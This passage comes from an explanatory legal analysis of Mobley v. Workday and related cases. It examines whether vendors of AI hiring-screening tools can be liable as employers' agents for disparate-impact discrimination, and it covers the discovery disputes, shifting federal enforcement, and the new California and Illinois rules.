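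The age claim may fail on appeal. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. HR Dive reported that Lin rejected this argument again in March 2026. Law360's running record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. Workday can still raise the point on appeal after a final judgment.

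On June 22, 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for applicants who live outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also held that an agent is liable under California law for its own conduct, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable.

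The same ruling allowed Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, to argue that hiring software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. Applicants seldom state a disability, but a tool might still penalize them for signs of one. Lin removed a claim of bias against an Asian American applicant and a claim that Workday was liable for using the tools to hire its own staff, because the plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add either.

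The plaintiffs now want nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

No court has found that Workday's tools are biased. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that, on a motion to dismiss, a court decides whether the plaintiffs would have a claim if everything in their complaint were true. Lin's rulings on who may join the case and what evidence the sides must exchange also don't decide whether the complaint is true.

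### What the 1.1 billion applications are

Accounts of the case often cite 1.1 billion applications. Chang gives this figure as the reason the collective may be the largest ever certified. In the 2025 order, Lin quoted Workday's statement that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period.

The figure comes from a brief in which Workday argued that the collective would be unmanageably large. The brief started from the plaintiffs' estimate that people had submitted 266 million applications through Workday in 2023 and received 24 million job offers. It extended this to the period since September 2020, which had lasted about four and a half years:

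(266 million − 24 million) × 4.5 ≈ 1.09 billion

The brief also cites a declaration that Workday's customers "received" more than 1.1 billion applications through its recruiting product between 2020 and 2024. The figure includes all applications, whatever the outcome.

Both figures count applications, not people, and one person may have submitted hundreds. They include applications from people under 40 and applications to employers that never turned on an AI feature. Neither figure shows how many people are in the collective or how many people Workday's AI rejected.

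### Whether Workday makes the decision

In the 2025 brief, Workday compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word. Customers buy the product off the shelf, turn features on or off, and can read every application. It can reject people automatically, but only under conditions the customer sets, such as an applicant's refusal to relocate. Workday says its AI never decides whom to advance or reject.

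If this is right, a rejection at 1:50 a.m. might have come from a knock-out question the employer wrote, which would make Workday more like a company that makes spreadsheet software. But Judge Lin has held that an AI tool can take part in a decision without making it alone. One disputed feature compares an applicant's skills with the job and labels the match "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." She reasoned that an applicant labeled "low" could have been denied a recommendation even if a recruiter sent the rejection.

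Chang defends vendor liability on different grounds, using the common-law meaning of "agent." Title VII doesn't define the term, and in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) the Supreme Court held that undefined terms of this kind normally keep their common-law meaning. Courts usually take that meaning from the *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the law by legal experts. It sets four conditions: the employer agrees to the arrangement, the vendor agrees to it, the vendor acts on the employer's behalf, and the vendor is subject to the employer's control. Chang thinks the first three are plainly met when an employer signs up with Workday and uploads its vacancies.

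Control is much harder to establish. An employer can order a recruiter to stop favoring graduates of one college, but if it rents a model, it may be unable to detect the same preference, let alone correct it. Chang accepts that employers can't inspect the vendor's rules or supervise them as they operate. On an ordinary understanding of control, the vendor is therefore an independent business selling a service, and Title VII's definition doesn't mention such businesses.

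Chang answers that the law requires a right to control, whether or not the employer uses it. A client can't dictate a lawyer's professional judgment, but the lawyer is still the client's agent. Employers can likewise end the contract, turn off a feature, audit the results or overrule a recommendation.

Customers have similar powers over almost any software. An employer can cancel its spreadsheet subscription and ignore what the spreadsheet shows, yet Lin excluded the spreadsheet's maker, so these powers can't be what separates an agent from a seller. Chang separates them by "decisional weight," meaning how far the tool determines the outcome. That may be a fair way to decide who should answer for a rejection, but it can conflict with a test based on control, because the more a model decides by itself, the more weight it has and the less the employer controls it.

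Lin's reasoning has the same tension. A 1993 appeals court ruling, *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, held that individual supervisors aren't liable as agents, partly because employers already have enough control over their staff to stop them from discriminating. Lin distinguished Workday because its tools weren't alleged to be under its customers' tight control. That is a good reason to make the vendor liable, since the employer may be unable to fix the model. But a higher court that applied the common-law definition strictly could treat this lack of control as a reason to find no agency.

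The delegation argument is therefore safer than the control argument. In *Spirt* (1982), which Lin also relied on, an appeals court held a pension plan's administrator liable because an employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. The court focused on the function the employer had handed over, and the same approach would cover screening job applicants. But Lin is a trial judge whose rulings don't bind other courts, and she noted that the appeals court above hers hadn't addressed third-party agents.

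### Vendors whose tools only recommend

Under Chang's test, a vendor is clearly an agent if its tool rejects people before anyone reads their applications, and clearly not one if it supplies a database that doesn't score anyone. The answer is uncertain for tools that only recommend. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendation, but not if they weigh it as one consideration among several.

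The experiments on human review suggest that many vendors could qualify as agents. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study usually followed even a biased AI, although the Danish recruiters whom Kaya and Bogers studied often searched beyond the AI's suggestions. So the same vendor could be an agent for one client and only a supplier to another.

Bot Mutiny reports that Workday opposes a class action by arguing that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. Judge Lin took a different view in 2025. She treated the main question as whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants, however much weight each employer gives its results, but she was applying the more lenient standard for preliminarily certifying a collective action.

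General language models may fall outside agency law. Chang argues that a company that publishes an open model isn't the agent of an employer that downloads it, because the employer hasn't delegated anything to the company. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot and writes her own instructions would probably remain the decision-maker under Chang's test. If so, her employer alone would be liable for any discrimination, although it knows less about the model than the developer does.

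### Why proof is still hard

To prove disparate impact by age, the *Mobley* plaintiffs need each applicant's age, score and outcome. When they asked for the group data used to check the models for bias, Workday replied that "no such data exists," and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) accepted this.

The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. In May 2025, Judge Lin had expected Workday to be able to access data to notify applicants, because its contracts allowed this under a court order. A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over the customers' data as evidence. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that a company has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and Workday's contracts say the customer owns the data.

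The plaintiffs also subpoenaed employers for the data, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some employers told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together. The plaintiffs did, however, win access to reports on the makeup of Workday's own workforce, which are relevant because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

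By November, Workday was arguing that the plaintiffs' expert hadn't analyzed age, because the data obtained for the case didn't include it. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. These are serious weaknesses in the plaintiffs' case, but they are poor evidence that the tools are fair, since nobody has yet been able to compare older and younger applicants. Graduation years could serve as a rough substitute for age where employers have them.

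Workday's one argument that bears on causation is that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. If AI were the main reason for the rejections, applicants should have done better where the feature was off. But most applications fail everywhere, so the declarations could easily hide a difference in success rates. If older applicants got interviews 4% of the time without the feature and 2% with it, nearly every declaration would still describe a rejection.

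The plaintiffs also have to show that the disputed features amount to one practice. Workday says two companies built its three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. A jury might find one feature biased but not another, which would leave only some of the applicants with a claim.

### What the federal retreat changed

The Trump administration has withdrawn much of the federal government's support for disparate impact claims. Three measures are relevant to screening tools, but Chang points out that none of them changed the text of Title VII.

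| Measure | What it did | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC withdrawal of guidance, January 2025 | Removed the agency's 2023 explanation of how disparate impact applies to hiring algorithms | The law that the guidance explained |
| Executive Order 14281, April 2025 | Told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority | Applicants' right to sue employers and their agents |
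| Justice Department rule, December 2025 | Ended its disparate impact rules under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money | Title VII, which covers employment |

The executive order declares a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts." A president can direct agencies to stop bringing disparate impact cases, but can't repeal a provision Congress enacted. The order also doesn't cover disparate treatment, so it wouldn't rule out another case like the one against iTutorGroup.

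In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Workday used the decision to argue that an earlier ruling in favor of older job applicants had depended on deference to the EEOC. Lin rejected that argument, and Chang argues that treating a vendor as an employer's agent is even safer ground because it rests on the statute's own words. That seems right, but a court could still read those words more narrowly than Lin did.

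Applicants lose more in practice than in legal rights. The EEOC supported Mobley in court in 2024. It can also investigate an employer and demand records before anyone sues, while a rejected applicant has to find lawyers willing to fund years of argument over data. Fisher Phillips expects fewer federal cases of this kind and more private suits and state claims.

Private enforcement depends heavily on the lawyers involved. In January 2026, a week before their request for class certification was due, Mobley's lawyers asked for six more months, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). They blamed Workday for late and incomplete evidence. Lin replied that they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel," Law360 reports. If a case about thousands of applicants fails because of its lawyers, the public won't learn from it whether the tool was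 biased.

### California and Illinois

California's regulations answer part of the agency question. Since October 2025, they have defined an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer," and they expressly include work done through automated systems. The definition doesn't mention control, so a vendor in California can't rely on the objection about control raised against the federal theory. The regulations also require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, which should help applicants whose cases take that long.

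Lin's ruling, the California regulations and the *Mobley* plaintiffs' latest complaint were not very independent of one another, although Chang treats them as independent and their agreement as strong evidence that the theory is sound. California finalized its definition after Lin's ruling, and the plaintiffs had good reason to adopt the language of a judge who had ruled for them. The regulations matter because they are law in a large state, whatever they show about the federal statute.

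An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, so an applicant doesn't have to prove intent. It also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. These provisions apply to employers, so they don't settle when a vendor is liable. Unlike New York City's law, the amendment doesn't require a bias audit.

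### Suing the employer instead

An applicant who sues an employer avoids the agency dispute. In August 2025, Arshon Harper, a Black information technology worker, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan. He alleged that it had rejected him for almost all of the roughly 150 jobs he applied for. According to his complaint, the company's hiring software, supplied by iCIMS, scored applicants on details that can act as proxies for race, such as colleges and zip codes. He claimed disparate treatment and disparate impact.

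*Harper v. Sirius XM* is simpler than *Mobley* because Sirius XM is plainly an employer and can't easily argue that someone else controls its own applicants' records. But Harper's 150 rejections by one company, like Mobley's 100 by many, don't show how other Black applicants fared or whether White applicants with similar experience did better. Even a complete victory for Harper would change hiring at only one company. If the fault lay in the vendor's model, its other clients could keep using it until someone sued them too.
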